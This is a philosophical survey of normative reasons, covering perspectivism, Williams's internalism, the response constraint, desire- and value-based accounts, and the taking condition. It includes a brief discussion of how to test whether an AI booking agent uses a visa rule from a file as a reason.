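Way and Whiting think "able" is ambiguous. Serena, a tennis player, is on a plane with her racket in the hold. She has the *general* ability to serve, because she knows how, but not the *specific* ability, because she can't do it here and now. You can have the general ability to take an umbrella because it is raining even when you don't know it is, so premise 2 is false if it concerns general ability. The argument therefore needs specific ability throughout. But premise 1 is then a strong claim, and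 an objectivist can ask why anyone should believe it.

Lord answers that if you ought to do something, you must be able to do it in a way that earns you credit. He says the only way Jenny could have done what Thomson thinks she ought to do was "by doing something idiotic", like standing in the dark for no reason she could give.

Way and Whiting reply with a case about a doctor whose patient has a painful, fatal disease. Drug A would cure it, and drug B would only relieve the pain. If she tries to give one, she won't be able to give the other. She is unable to give A, but she doesn't know this, and all her evidence suggests that she can. She gives B, because it will relieve the pain.

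If you ought to do only what you can do, it seems the doctor ought to give B. Lord can't easily reject that principle, because premise 1 entails it. But the doctor can't give B in a way that reflects well on her, since as far as she can tell, she is passing over a complete cure. So it seems you sometimes ought to do something you can't do in a way that reflects well on you.

According to Way, Lord agrees that the doctor ought to give B, but thinks she deserves *partial* credit because she shows concern for her patient's pain, though also indifference to the patient's life. Way finds this unconvincing. Lord objected in the light switch case that morality can't require us to be idiotic, and if that is right, it is hard to see how it could require us to be grossly indifferent. The case is also a problem for Lord's view that what we ought to do is the same as what rationality requires, since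 he has to say that rationality requires the doctor to give B. But if her main aim is to save her patient, giving B would be plainly irrational on her evidence.

This defeats one argument for perspectivism but doesn't show that objectivism is true, and Way and Whiting don't claim that it does. Fox argues for perspectivism in another way, claiming that a normative theory can sometimes guide action correctly and that it never could if objectivism were true. But both sides can agree that possessing a reason matters for some purposes. Even if Jenny objectively ought to have left the switch alone, we can't criticise her for flipping it, because she had no access to the fact that made it wrong.

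### The visa rule in the file

In variant B of the flight case, the AI agent has read a file that states the visa rule. We can call a fact *available* to the agent if its input states the fact, leaving open whether the agent believes or knows it. The wife's words were available to the father in much the same way, but he did not use them.

Suppose the agent books the flight anyway. Several things could have gone wrong, and we could try to tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

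| What went wrong | Human parallel | Change that should stop the booking |
|---|---|---|
| The rule had no effect on the output | The father with his magazine | Repeat the rule next to the traveller's request |
| The model did not connect the rule with the trip's failing | Lois | Add that airlines turn away passengers without the visa |
| The agent had no way to choose another flight | The surgeon without equipment | Give it access to other flights |

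Telling the agent that airlines turn away people without a visa also mentions visas again, so it might change the booking only by drawing the model's processing to the rule. A fair comparison would add a sentence of similar length about visas that leaves out the consequence, such as one saying which office issues them. If only the sentence about airlines changed the booking, that would be good evidence that the rule was available all along and that the agent had lacked the competence to use it. We could also ask the agent to list the countries in the file that require a visa. A correct list would show that the text can affect its output, but not that it affects the booking.

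Avoiding the flight doesn't yet show that the agent is competent, because it might avoid any flight whenever the word "visa" appears in a file. So we should also change the facts that make the rule matter. If the traveller already has the visa, or if the file shows that travellers with her passport don't need one, a competent agent would book the cheapest flight. If this were the only flight that could get her to a funeral, and she could get a visa online in an hour, a competent agent would tell her so instead of ruling the flight out. An agent that avoided countries requiring visas no matter what else was at stake would have the sort of disposition Way warns about, one that responds to a reason without regard to its weight.

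What an agent books is better evidence of whether it uses the rule as a reason than what it says about the rule, although asking would be easier. Someone can judge that a fact is a reason without using it as one, or use it as one despite judging otherwise. Safaei imagines Jane, whose emotions reliably lead her to do the right thing. A clever professor convinces her that she must never break a promise, but she later breaks one to help a man in urgent need, while believing that she shouldn't. Safaei thinks that Jane responds competently to the man's need despite her mistaken judgement. In Lord's charity example, the man makes the right judgement, but it has no effect on what he does. An agent might likewise explain transit visas perfectly and still book the flight.

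A short program that checked every layover against a table of visa rules and the traveller's documents could pass many of these booking tests, but hardly anyone would say that it possesses a reason. We could raise the standard by requiring competence with reasons that no programmer had foreseen. For example, a note in the file might say that the traveller is afraid of a violent ex-husband who works at the layover airport, and the table would not help with that. But if the program has nothing that could make the visa rule a reason *for it*, no amount of added competence will supply what is missing.

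## Whether an agent's reasons must be able to move her

A fire gives the tenants of a burning building a reason to go downstairs, but it doesn't give the lift one. One popular explanation is that a tenant could go down for that reason, whereas a lift can't do anything for a reason. On this view, a being's reasons must be able to move it to act. Bernard Williams used this idea to argue that a person's reasons depend on what she already cares about.

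Everyday decisions give the idea some support. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max and Caroline are deciding whether to go to a restaurant that serves onion rings the size of doughnuts but where parking nearby is difficult. If they both feel drawn by the onion rings and put off by the parking, that is some sign, though perhaps an imperfect one, that each fact is a reason.

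### Williams's argument

*Internal and external reasons* (Williams 1981) distinguishes two readings of the sentence "She has a reason to do it". The sentence is true on the *internal* reading only if doing it would serve some motive of hers, while on the *external* reading it can be true whatever her motives are. Internalism about reasons holds that an agent's reasons depend on what she wants or could come to want by sound deliberation, and externalism denies this.

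Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of reflection on what he cares about would lead him to enlist. Learning this wouldn't make his family take back their claim, so they must mean it externally. Philosophers usually reconstruct Williams's case against such claims roughly as follows:

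1. A fact is a reason for someone to do something only if she could do it for that reason.
2. She could do it for that reason only if sound deliberation from her present motivations would lead her to be moved by it.
3. So a fact is a reason for someone to do something only if sound deliberation from her present motivations would lead her to be moved by it.

Premise 1 is the *response constraint*, and we can call premise 2 the *motivation premise*. This is the argument that most philosophers discuss, although Finlay (2009) argues in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that they have misunderstood Williams.

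Williams supports the response constraint with an argument about explanation. If there are reasons for action, people must sometimes act for them, and when they do, those reasons help explain what they did. But the truth of the family's claim could never by itself explain anything Owen did, even enlisting, because the claim is supposed to be true even while he has no motive to enlist. To explain his enlisting, we would have to add that he had come to *believe* that the family tradition was a reason for him.

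The motivation premise is about how Owen could come to believe that he has a reason to enlist. His family might persuade him with a rousing speech, but their claim requires that he could reach this belief by thinking about the matter correctly. Williams objects that Owen has no existing motivation from which he could deliberate to that conclusion. If he could reason soundly from what he now cares about to enlisting, he would have an internal reason to enlist, and the example rules that out.

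Williams defines both motivation and deliberation broadly. Someone's motivations include her loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as her desires, and they needn't be selfish. Deliberating can mean finding the most convenient way to get what she wants, fitting several aims into one day, or working out what would make for an entertaining evening. It can also mean imagining an outcome so vividly that she starts to want it or stops wanting it. Williams admits that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and conversion, but he thinks this just means that it is sometimes unclear what reasons people have.

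His conclusion is still hard to accept in some cases. Suppose a man needs medicine but has no interest in preserving his health. He has made no factual mistake, and deliberating from what he does care about couldn't lead him to want the medicine. Williams accepts that this man has no reason to take it. He adds that we rarely know all this about anyone, and that when we tell such a person he has a reason, we usually suspect that he must want to be well at some level. If we drop that suspicion and still insist that he has a reason, we imply that he is irrational, an implication Williams calls "bluff". We could instead call the man imprudent, just as we can call other people cruel or selfish without claiming that they are ignoring reasons of their own.

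### Nate and Joel

Schroeder's book *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) contains two well-known counterexamples to the response constraint. In one, Nate loves successful surprise parties in his honour and can't stand unsuccessful ones. His friends are hiding in the living room to surprise him. This seems to be a reason for him to go in. But if he found out about the party, it would no longer be a surprise and he would no longer have the reason. So it seems he can't go in *for* that reason.

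Joel's career, wife, friends, family, basketball season tickets and love of surfing all tie him to Los Angeles. He also loves an ice cream that he can get only in Madison, Wisconsin. The ice cream is a reason for him to move to Madison, but it is massively outweighed, and he cares so much about everything else that he couldn't move there for it. You might weaken the constraint to require only that Joel be able to feel some slight pull towards Madison. Schroeder replies that Joel feels no conflict at all.

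Some philosophers deny that the party is a reason for Nate to go in. Perhaps it is only a reason for him to be glad if he does, or for his friends to send him in. *Normative reasons and motivational capacities* (Caldas 2024) points out that such neighbouring reasons exist in almost any case. The gasoline in Bernie's glass is a reason for him to be glad when someone warns him, but it is also a reason for him not to drink.

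Caldas also describes a case in which Nate's friends have prepared a surprise birthday party at his home, while his relatives, who have forgotten his birthday, are having a dull lunch at his grandmother's. Because of the party, it seems that Nate ought to go home. If he goes to the lunch and hears about the party the next day, he can sensibly think that he should have gone home, and he would naturally explain this by mentioning the party. This seems a good argument for counting the party as a reason, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks that what you ought to do depends only on what you are in a position to know.

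Paakkunainen's *Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?* (2017) discusses examples like Nate's that Julia Markovits collected. If you are under the delusion that you are James Bond, that is an excellent reason for you to see a psychiatrist, but you can't act on it, because you would have to realise that you are not James Bond. Another of Markovits's examples is less of a threat to the requirement that reasons be able to move the agent. After landing a stricken airliner on the Hudson River, Captain Sullenberger said that he had thought of nothing but the landing. His passengers' lives were surely a reason for him to land safely. He may have landed better for not thinking about them, but nothing suggests that he was *unable* to act for their sake.

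### What does "could" mean?

Whether Nate and Joel refute the response constraint depends on what "could act for a reason" means. If it means that someone could do so here and now, knowing the relevant fact, the constraint is false. Its defenders have looked for a sense of "could" that is easier to satisfy but still rules something out.

Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting*, argues that Nate could go into the living room for the reason that there is a party there, even if he didn't know about it. LeTrain, whom Nate trusts, is an excellent judge of Nate's reasons. She knows about the party but tells him only that he has a reason to go in. Nate believes her and goes in. If there had been no party, LeTrain would not have said this and Nate would not have gone in. Sound reasoning connects the party with what Nate does, although LeTrain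 does part of it.

If LeTrain had been mistaken and Nate had found only a half-eaten pizza, he would say that there had been no reason for him to come in after all. This counts against the objection that Nate's reason is just that LeTrain told him he had one, because if it were, what he said would be false. Sinclair adds that even if Nate does act on her advice, he may also be acting on the fact that there is a party.

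Sinclair takes "could" to mean either that Nate's acting for the reason involves no contradiction or that he could act for it after deliberating rationally. Relying on a good adviser is rational, so Nate meets the condition on either reading. This result depends mostly on Sinclair's loose account of acting for a reason, which doesn't require the agent to know what the reason is. Williams allows that people can act on the word of a trusted authority, but he treats this as secondary to acting on a particular consideration.

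Sinclair suggests that we might loosen the account further. Tate enjoys aimless walks and loves coming across spider webs on them. Loco knows that there are webs in a nearby glade and that Tate unconsciously prefers well-lit paths, so he lights the path to the glade, and she wanders in. Sinclair doesn't insist that Tate acts for the reason that there are webs in the glade, but he thinks it isn't obvious that she doesn't. To most people, it will seem that Loco acts for this reason and Tate doesn't. If we said that Tate acts for it, the response constraint would no longer explain why the fire isn't a reason for the lift, because an engineer can do all the thinking for a lift, as Loco does for Tate.

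In *Reasons and Guidance*, Way and Whiting still require the agent herself to be able to do the reasoning, but they weaken the kind of ability she needs. They use the earlier distinction between a tennis player's general ability to serve and her inability to serve without her racket. On their view, a fact is a reason for you to act only if you have the *general* ability to do that sort of thing for that sort of reason. Joel easily meets this condition, because he can go to an ice cream parlour for the sake of ice cream. His other attachments interfere with this ability when it comes to moving to Madison, but he still has it. Way and Whiting point out that we should expect this with any badly outweighed reason, since someone who responds well to reasons may be unable to act on the weak ones.

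Nate is harder to accommodate. He has no general ability to go to places because there is a surprise party for him there. But he can go into a house because a surprise gift is waiting there, if only the gift's contents are a surprise. He can also do things because they would bring about something he loves. So whether he has the required ability depends on how specifically we describe it.

Way and Whiting argue against describing the ability very finely. Elliot has never heard of iron, so he can't eat spinach for the reason that it contains iron, but we would still advise him to eat it on those grounds. Way and Whiting suggest that the ability should match the explanation of why the fact is a reason. The party is a reason for Nate because going in would promote something he loves, so he needs the ability to do things because they promote something he loves. This avoids choosing a level of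 description just to get the right answer about Nate, but it means we need some idea of what makes a fact a reason before we can apply the constraint.

In *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, Robertson (2019) suggests another solution. Several facts usually contribute to a single reason. Ann's reason to take an umbrella involves the rain, her going outside and the discomfort of arriving soaked. We can describe such a reason in many ways, and Robertson argues that someone may be able to act on it under one description but not another. Nate might then act on the fact that there is a party while thinking of it in a way that doesn't spoil the surprise. This works only if a fact remains the same reason however we describe it, which Sinclair denies. He thinks the fact that someone promised to carry your bags is a reason for them to do so, but that the same fact described in terms of particles is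 not.

Way and Whiting's version survives both counterexamples, but it no longer supports what Williams said about Owen. If Owen sometimes acts out of pride, by entering tennis tournaments or signing up for anti-war demonstrations, then he has the general ability to sign up for things for reasons of pride, and the constraint doesn't prevent family pride from being a reason for him to join the army. To exclude that reason, Williams needs a stricter sense of "could", and Joel is a counterexample to the constraint in that sense. Way and Whiting add that a follower of Williams could settle for saying that Owen's reason is very weak. They see no good grounds for allowing Joel a reason to move while denying Owen a reason to enlist. The two men do want different things, since Joel likes this very ice cream and Owen's pride has never extended to soldiering. But the response constraint was supposed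 to show why wants matter, so a defense of it can't simply assume that they do.

Caldas rejects the constraint on any reading that requires the agent to believe the fact she acts on, and leaves aside looser versions like Way and Whiting's. He proposes a weaker rule, that there is a reason for you to do something only if you can do it for some reason or other. You might be happier if you were six feet tall, but that isn't a reason for you to be six feet tall, because being a certain height isn't something you can do for a reason. Nate can go into the living room for plenty of reasons, so the rule allows that the party is a reason for him to go. This weaker rule may be enough if we only want to know which beings can have reasons at all. It excludes the lift on the right sort of grounds, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to act on every reason there is for her.

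### Can reason move someone whatever she wants?

Williams's critics have also attacked the motivation premise. Christine Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986) accepts that reasons must be able to move people, but only insofar as those people are rational. If there are principles that any rational person can follow, whatever she wants, then sound deliberation could give her a new motive. We have to know what the principles of reason are before we can know what reason can motivate people to do. Williams therefore can't use a limit on motivation to rule out principles that any rational person can follow.

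Suppose a woman wants to keep her teeth and knows that only a dentist can save them, but she is too frightened to make an appointment. We would say that she has a reason to go and that fear has stopped her from responding to it. Korsgaard can say something similar about a selfish man who is unmoved by someone else's need, if she can show that reason itself requires him to take that need into account.

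That condition is far from obvious, and Williams thinks his opponents have to show that it holds. One attempt is to say that any rational agent is disposed to do whatever he believes there is reason for him to do, so Owen would acquire a motive as soon as he believed his family. Williams replies that this only postpones the problem, because it doesn't explain what Owen would believe. If he would believe that rational deliberation leads to enlisting, we need to know how that could be true.

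The two sides seem closer than their labels suggest. Williams's conclusion could be true and everyone could still have moral reasons, if there are principles that lead every rational person to care about others. Without such principles, Korsgaard's reply doesn't help Owen's family make their case. We can't tell from the motivation premise whether such principles exist.

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), discusses another of Williams's examples, a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams is willing to call him cruel or inconsiderate. Scanlon argues that if the man's indifference to her feelings is a defect in him, her feelings must be a reason for him, because otherwise there is nothing he is failing to see. Scanlon doesn't think this makes the man irrational, a word he keeps for people who fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons. So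 an externalist doesn't have to accuse the man of irrationality, which is the accusation Williams calls bluff.

Williams could reply that not all the good qualities a person might lack consist in noticing reasons. A man with no sense of humour lacks something, but it would be odd to say that every joke is a reason he has failed to respond to. Still, cruelty, more than humourlessness, looks like a failure to give certain facts proper weight.

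Derek Parfit's externalism is most plausible in a case like that of the man who needs medicine. Parfit holds that the man's reasons to take it come from facts about the medicine, such as the years of good life it would bring, and not from his desires. Way and Whiting list Parfit among those who accept the response constraint. To hold both views, he has to think that recognising a reason can move someone who had no relevant motive beforehand. Robertson reports that Parfit also seems to object that the argument begs the question by assuming that normative reasons must be connected with motivation. This objection is hard to press against someone who accepts the response constraint, because the constraint itself makes that connection.

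*The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* warns that appeals to intuitions about cases can't convince anyone who doesn't share them, and that refuting one argument for internalism doesn't show that internalism is false. Most people probably think that the man has a reason to take his medicine. Internalists can reply that people are noticing only that taking it would be good for him. To settle the matter, we need to look at what makes a fact a reason for someone.

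### Desires, values or neither

Schroeder thinks that all reasons depend on desires, but he rejects the response constraint, so his account doesn't rely on Williams's argument. *Humean agent-neutral reasons?* (Evers 2009) quotes his definition. In plainer words, a fact is a reason for someone to do something when she has a desire and the fact helps explain why doing that thing would promote what she desires. An action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than doing nothing would.

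This explains why the dancing at the party was a reason for Ronnie but not for Bradley, who has no wish to dance. Ronnie's desire enables the dancing to be a reason for him but isn't part of that reason, so he can deliberate well by thinking about the dancing and not about himself. Under the definition, the party is also a reason for Nate to go in, because it explains why going in would promote something he wants.

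An obvious objection to grounding reasons in desires is that it gives people too few reasons. If Katie needs help, that seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, even someone who doesn't care about her. Schroeder answers that almost any desire might be enough to ground such a reason. He models this on the reason to believe a proposition only if it is true. Suppose Mary wants new shoes. A mistake about something remote from shoes can lead to other mistakes, one of which could stop her from getting them, so her desire gives her a reason to avoid even the remote mistake.

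Evers doubts that this works. If believing some abstract proposition in metaphysics is no more likely to help Mary get shoes than not believing it, her desire for shoes gives her no reason to believe it. It also isn't clear what "doing nothing" means. If it means sitting still, nobody could ever have a reason to sit still, since sitting still can't make anything more likely than sitting still does. And even if Schroeder's calculation gave the right result, many philosophers would object to making someone's reason to help Katie depend on how useful helping her is for getting something else.

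The definition also seems to give people too many reasons. In a review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sobel points out that on Schroeder's view you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains some nutrients you want. Schroeder accepts that such reasons exist but says they are tiny. He says we think they don't exist because mentioning a reason usually suggests that it is worth considering. This reply requires him to deny that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire behind it and to how well the action promotes what is desired. Otherwise, someone who badly wanted to count blades of grass would have a strong reason to do it.

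Sobel argues that Schroeder can't separate weight from promotion so completely. Suppose you have a 50% chance of getting something you want. One action would raise it to 51%, and another would lower it to 49%. Only the first promotes what you want, so your desire gives you some reason to do it and no reason to do the other. In this case, you must have a stronger reason for the action that does more for your desire. This makes Schroeder's separation look less natural, though it doesn't prove that weight always follows promotion.

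A *value-based* account explains reasons in terms of what is good. Joseph Raz, for example, holds roughly that a fact is a reason for an action if it makes the action good in some respect. The medicine's effects are then a reason for the sick man to take it whether or not he cares about them. Wanting to count blades of grass gives you no reason to count them unless there is something good about doing so. The account can also explain why Ronnie and Bradley have different reasons, since Ronnie would enjoy the dancing and Bradley would not.

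A value-based account of reasons faces a difficulty, because things that have no reasons can also bring about good outcomes. Way and Whiting compare Lilian, whose garden is dry, with the clouds above it. It would be good if Lilian turned on the sprinkler or if it rained, but only Lilian has a reason to water the garden. Similarly, Robertson says that if a family will go hungry unless their food is left alone, that counts in favour of its being left alone, but it would be overblown to say that termites have a reason not to eat it. The account therefore needs a further condition on who can have reasons. Way and Whiting's general ability and Caldas's rule are two candidates.

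Scanlon and Parfit think that we can't analyse the relation. If someone asks what "counts in favour" means, we can only offer another phrase for the same thing. Such *primitivists* can still say that the dancing is a reason for Ronnie because he would enjoy it, but they deny that being a reason *consists* in some fact about enjoyment, desire or goodness. This lets them accept their judgements about cases without having to fit them to an analysis, which is an advantage if every proposed analysis gets some cases wrong. But primitivists accept unexplained normative facts, and Evers notes that part of the appeal of a desire-based account is that it avoids them.

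### Beings that lack wants, welfare or the power to respond

The accounts differ most clearly over beings unlike us:

| Being | Desire-based (Schroeder) | Value-based | Primitivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing | No reasons | Reasons, if what is good can move it | Left open |
| Wants things but can't fare well or badly | Reasons to get what it wants | Reasons, but none from its own good | Left open |
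| Can't respond at all | No reasons, if desires are partly dispositions to act | No reasons, given a further condition | No reasons, given a further condition |

If a being that nothing attracts or repels stood beside a pond where a child was drowning, Schroeder's definition would give it no reason to do anything. He also doubts that a being without any desires would be an agent. On a value-based account, the child's life could be a reason for the being to wade in. But if the account also requires that the being be able to act for such reasons, it matters whether seeing the child's danger could move it. Followers of Hume think that a belief can't move anyone without a desire already in place. If they are right, the being has no reasons even on this value-based account. Otherwise, it might see the danger and wade in, and it would then be natural to say that it wanted to save the child. In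 that case, a being with no desires now might still have reasons, as long as it could acquire desires.

Suppose a being wants to know how many blades of grass there are in a park, although nothing is ever good or bad *for* it. It doesn't enjoy counting or mind losing count. On Schroeder's account, it has reasons to count the grass and to stop anyone from mowing it, because his definition doesn't involve welfare. On a value-based account, it has no reason to count unless the number is worth knowing. It could still have a reason to pull the child out of the pond, because that would be good for the child. A primitivist would have to judge the case directly. Some philosophers would deny that such a being is possible, because they think getting what you want is what makes your life go well.

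Clouds and lifts have no wants and can't respond to reasons, so it is easy to confuse the two deficiencies. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson separates them by imagining the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground who think, feel and have desires about the weather but are incapable of any behaviour. Suppose one of them wants shade. Putting up an umbrella would promote what it wants, so by Schroeder's definition alone, it has a reason to put one up. Schroeder can resist this because he thinks that a desire partly consists in a disposition to act, which would mean that the Watchers don't have desires. Otherwise he needs to add that people have reasons only for things they can do. The value-based and primitivist accounts need a similar addition to avoid giving reasons to the Watchers and the clouds.

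In the flight case, the visa rule is a reason for the *traveller* to avoid the flight on all these views. She wants to reach her destination, and being turned away at the airport would be bad for her. Whether the rule is also a reason for the AI agent is less clear. On Schroeder's account, it is one only if the agent wants something that avoiding the flight would promote, such as getting the traveller to her destination. On a value-based account, the harm to the traveller might be enough even if the agent has no welfare of its own, provided the agent can act for reasons of that kind.

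## What it is to act for a reason

The fire gave the tenant a reason to leave the building, but she didn't leave *for* that reason, because she left to get away from her brother. Acting for a reason requires some connection between the reason and the action, which was missing between the fire and her leaving.

### Davidson's causal account

Acting for a reason cannot simply require that the reason explain the action, as *Reasoning First* (Hieronymi, 2019) shows. Jae leaves a store because she thinks it is closing, but it is staying open. As with Othello, what she believed is false, so only the fact that she *believed* it can explain what she did.

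In a 1963 article, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", Donald Davidson therefore explained acting for a reason in terms of states of mind. On his account, someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief that together make sense of the action also cause it, in the right way. The tenant presumably wanted to be safe and believed that she would be safer outside, but this desire and belief played no part in causing her to leave. She left because she wanted to get away from her brother.

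Schlosser's *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* credits the account for replacing a mysterious connection between reasons and actions with ordinary causation, and for not requiring people to weigh pros and cons before they act. But the account depends heavily on the words "in the right way", as Davidson himself showed with an example.

A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the danger and believes that letting go would make him safe. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that he loses his grip. They make sense of letting go, and they cause him to let go, but he doesn't let go for a reason. Davidson suggested that the desire and belief have to work through a course of practical reasoning, but he despaired of saying in causal terms what that involves. Requiring a shorter chain of causes wouldn't help, because nervousness can cause a movement as quickly as a decision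 can.

Some philosophers respond that we explain an action by identifying what counted in favor of it from the agent's point of view, not by finding its causes. When we ask why Jae left, we want to know what, from her point of view, counted in favor of leaving. Her mistake about the store poses no problem for this view. But the tenant knew about both the fire and the quarrel, and from the tenant's point of view each counted in favor of leaving. We still need to know what makes the quarrel the reason for which the tenant left, and "it was what moved her" remains an attractive answer.

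Hieronymi thinks both approaches go wrong by relating reasons directly to actions and leaving out the person who thinks. On her view, a reason bears on a question, such as whether to let go of the rope, and the thinker settles that question and so sets herself to act. This fits the climber well, since he dropped the rope without settling whether to drop it. It is less clear that her view gives us a test, because instead of asking whether the desire and belief caused the action in the right way, we now have to ask whether they led the climber to settle a question or merely made something happen in him.

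Schlosser makes a different objection, which is that Davidson's account seems to attribute reasons to agents who, from their own point of view, have none. Someone can want a thing without seeing anything good about it, and can act on that desire while seeing nothing in favour of what she is doing. Unconscious influences can also cause an action, and occasionally even make sense of it, although the agent would not recognise them as her reasons.

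### Taking a consideration to be a reason

According to the *taking condition*, you act for a reason only if you represent it as a reason. The condition is meant to account for the agent's own perspective. In one of Schlosser's examples, Pete takes an umbrella because there are thick clouds overhead. He may do this out of habit, without deliberating, but it is still plausible that he takes the clouds, rather than his desire to stay dry, to be his reason.

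Many philosophers place a similar condition on inference. Someone who thinks that her keys are in her bag or her jacket, and that they aren't in her jacket, concludes that they are in her bag. These philosophers hold that she must take the first two thoughts to support the conclusion, or she would not be inferring it from them. McHugh and Way (2016) use this example in *Against the Taking Condition*, where they doubt that inference has to meet this condition.

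What makes the condition appealing for action is clearest when it fails. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, imagines a man with an extreme fear of fire who hears the alarm and sprints for the exit. The alarm is a reason to leave, and he runs because he hears it. But in his panic he doesn't register that the alarm counts in favour of leaving. We put his flight down to the fear inside him rather than to him. Silverstein sets out the argument that many philosophers draw from such cases:

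1. To act for a reason, you must respond to its normative force (that is, to its counting in favour of the action) and not just to the fact that is the reason.
2. You can respond to its normative force only by representing the fact as a reason.
3. So to act for a reason, you must represent it as a reason.

People also act for bad reasons, which have no normative force, so premise 1 has to allow for force that is merely apparent.

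The taking condition doesn't solve the problem of the climber. He might well think that his own safety counts in favour of letting go, and this thought might unnerve him. So even if acting for a reason requires taking something to be a reason, it must require more than that.

Kieran Setiya rejects premise 1. In his example, a man runs out of a burning house and leaves his family inside. When someone points this out, the man agrees that the danger doesn't justify running away, but says it is the reason for which he is doing so. Setiya holds that acting for reasons requires the capacity to know what explains your action, but not the separate capacity to be guided by what justifies it.

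Silverstein replies that the two capacities always seem to come together. If Setiya were right, some agents could act for reasons even though it made no sense to criticise them for acting for bad ones. Silverstein can't prove that there are no such agents, but he finds them hard to imagine. But dogs may be an example. A dog seems to run to the door because it hears its owner's car, and if the car turns out to be a neighbour's, nobody thinks the dog can be criticised for acting for a bad reason. Silverstein's reply is therefore strongest if we already agree that animals don't act for reasons in the full sense.

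Opponents of the taking condition dispute this. A three-year-old who sees snow and fetches her coat seems to fetch it because it is snowing. She probably doesn't have the concept of a reason, let alone of a normative reason. If acting for a reason requires applying this concept, she has never acted for one. Adults who act quickly or out of habit are less of a problem for the condition, because representing something as a reason needn't involve conscious thought.

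A defender could say that young children and animals act for reasons only in some thinner sense. The philosopher Jean Moritz Müller finds it hard to say what that sense would be. When we say that the girl and her father both put on their coats because it was snowing, we seem to mean the same thing about each of them.

### Treating a consideration as a reason

In *Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)*, Lord and Sylvan propose a condition that the girl can meet, which is that she *treat* the snow as a reason. Roughly, treating a consideration as a reason for something means being disposed to think and act in the ways that would be correct if it were one. The girl is disposed to reach for her coat when she sees snow, and perhaps to complain if she can't find it. She can have these dispositions without thinking about reasons.

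Lord and Sylvan are mainly interested in beliefs, and they see that this first version is too weak. A brain lesion could make someone believe one thing whenever she came to believe another, without reasoning from one to the other, much as the chip made a man turn on his air conditioner. You might add that she must be disposed to *reason* correctly, but that would be circular, because treating was supposed to help explain what reasoning is.

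They therefore replace the bare disposition with a competence, roughly a skill at meeting some standard. The standard can be a bad one, since people treat all sorts of things as reasons by mistake. Suppose Sam knows that Terry's car is in the driveway and believes that if Terry took the bus to work, the car would be there. He concludes that Terry took the bus, following the invalid rule that "if A then B" and B together imply A. Sam is competent at following this rule, so he treats the car's being there as a reason for his conclusion. Lord and Sylvan call this a *rule-relative* competence. A *robust* competence is relative to the correct rules.

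Believing something for a *good* reason requires a robust competence. The car in the driveway is good evidence that Terry took the bus, and Sam bases his belief on it. But suppose that Terry shares a lift to work on Wednesdays. The car is then poor evidence on a Wednesday, but Sam would still draw the same conclusion from it. He isn't sensitive to what makes the car a good reason when it is one. Lord and Sylvan conclude that the belief must be sustained by a competence to revise it if the reason stops being good enough, and that basing it on a reason that happens to be good isn't sufficient.

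It seems that someone can act for a good reason without being guided by what makes it good. Suppose a nurse brings a glass of water to any patient who complains of anything, and a patient complains of a headache caused by dehydration. The headache is a good reason to bring him water, and it is the nurse's reason for bringing it. But she would also have brought water to a patient who complained of having just drunk too much of it, so she isn't guided by what makes the headache a good reason.

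Müller thinks that this proposal distorts what it is to act for a reason, because it leaves out the agent's own view of what she is doing. He compares responding to a reason with answering a question. Someone who answers a question goes along with the demand it places on her, as well as producing suitable words at a suitable time. Likewise, someone who acts for a reason follows what at least seems to her to be a prompt, and she can't do that by accident. Dispositions might produce the right behaviour in someone who had no sense of following anything, but from her point of view it would be an accident that her action fitted the reason.

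Lord and Sylvan can point out that a competence is more than a set of dispositions, and that people exercise competences without knowing it. A skilled photographer may take a beautiful picture while believing it is a poor one, and its beauty is still no accident. Müller answers that she may be implicitly aware of what she is doing, in conflict with her explicit belief. He would keep the taking condition but allow the representation it requires to be implicit too. An implicit representation would be a real mental state and not just a set of dispositions, but a child who couldn't form beliefs about reasons could have one. It might also help explain the case of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery for what seem to be good reasons while believing that he is doing wrong.

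Müller's main difficulty is to say how a child with this implicit representation differs from one who merely has all the right dispositions. Lord and Sylvan have a similar difficulty. They don't define competence in simpler terms, so they don't explain what separates it from the effects of a brain lesion. With people, we can mostly rely on our ordinary sense of who is skilled and who is impaired, but that sense is a poor guide to anything very unlike a person.

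### The price of doing without the concept

Silverstein agrees that people don't always act under the thought that something justifies what they are doing. He points out that he can know what he has most reason to do and still deliberate about what to do. But he thinks that anyone who keeps premise 1 and rejects the taking condition has to accept a controversial claim about what reasons are.

His argument builds on a suggestion by David Velleman. Someone who knows Superman only as Clark Kent can have thoughts about him without thinking of him as Superman. Perhaps an agent can similarly respond to a reason's normative force while thinking of it in other terms. Velleman suggests that she might see how a consideration would help to explain her action, or make it intelligible. She could then respond to its force as a reason without using the concept of a reason.

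Silverstein argues that Velleman's suggestion works only if a consideration's power to explain an action is the same property as its normative force, just as thoughts about Clark Kent are about Superman only because Clark Kent *is* Superman. It isn't enough that the two properties always occur together. A vending machine that accepts coins of a certain size and weight isn't responding to their value, even if every coin of that size and weight is worth a pound.

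The same goes for any other feature of reasons we might substitute for explanatory power. We need a *reductive* account, such as Schroeder's desire-based theory, on which being a reason just is having some property we can describe without normative words. If Schroeder's theory is right, the girl who wants to be warm and sees that the snow will make her cold without a coat may already be responding to the snow's normative force. Primitivists like Scanlon and Parfit can't say this.

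Silverstein concludes that these three claims can't all be true:

- People sometimes act for a reason without representing it as a reason.
- Acting for a reason requires responding to its normative force, real or apparent.
- We can't reduce normative force to anything non-normative.

Silverstein gives up the third. Setiya gives up the second, and defenders of the taking condition give up the first.

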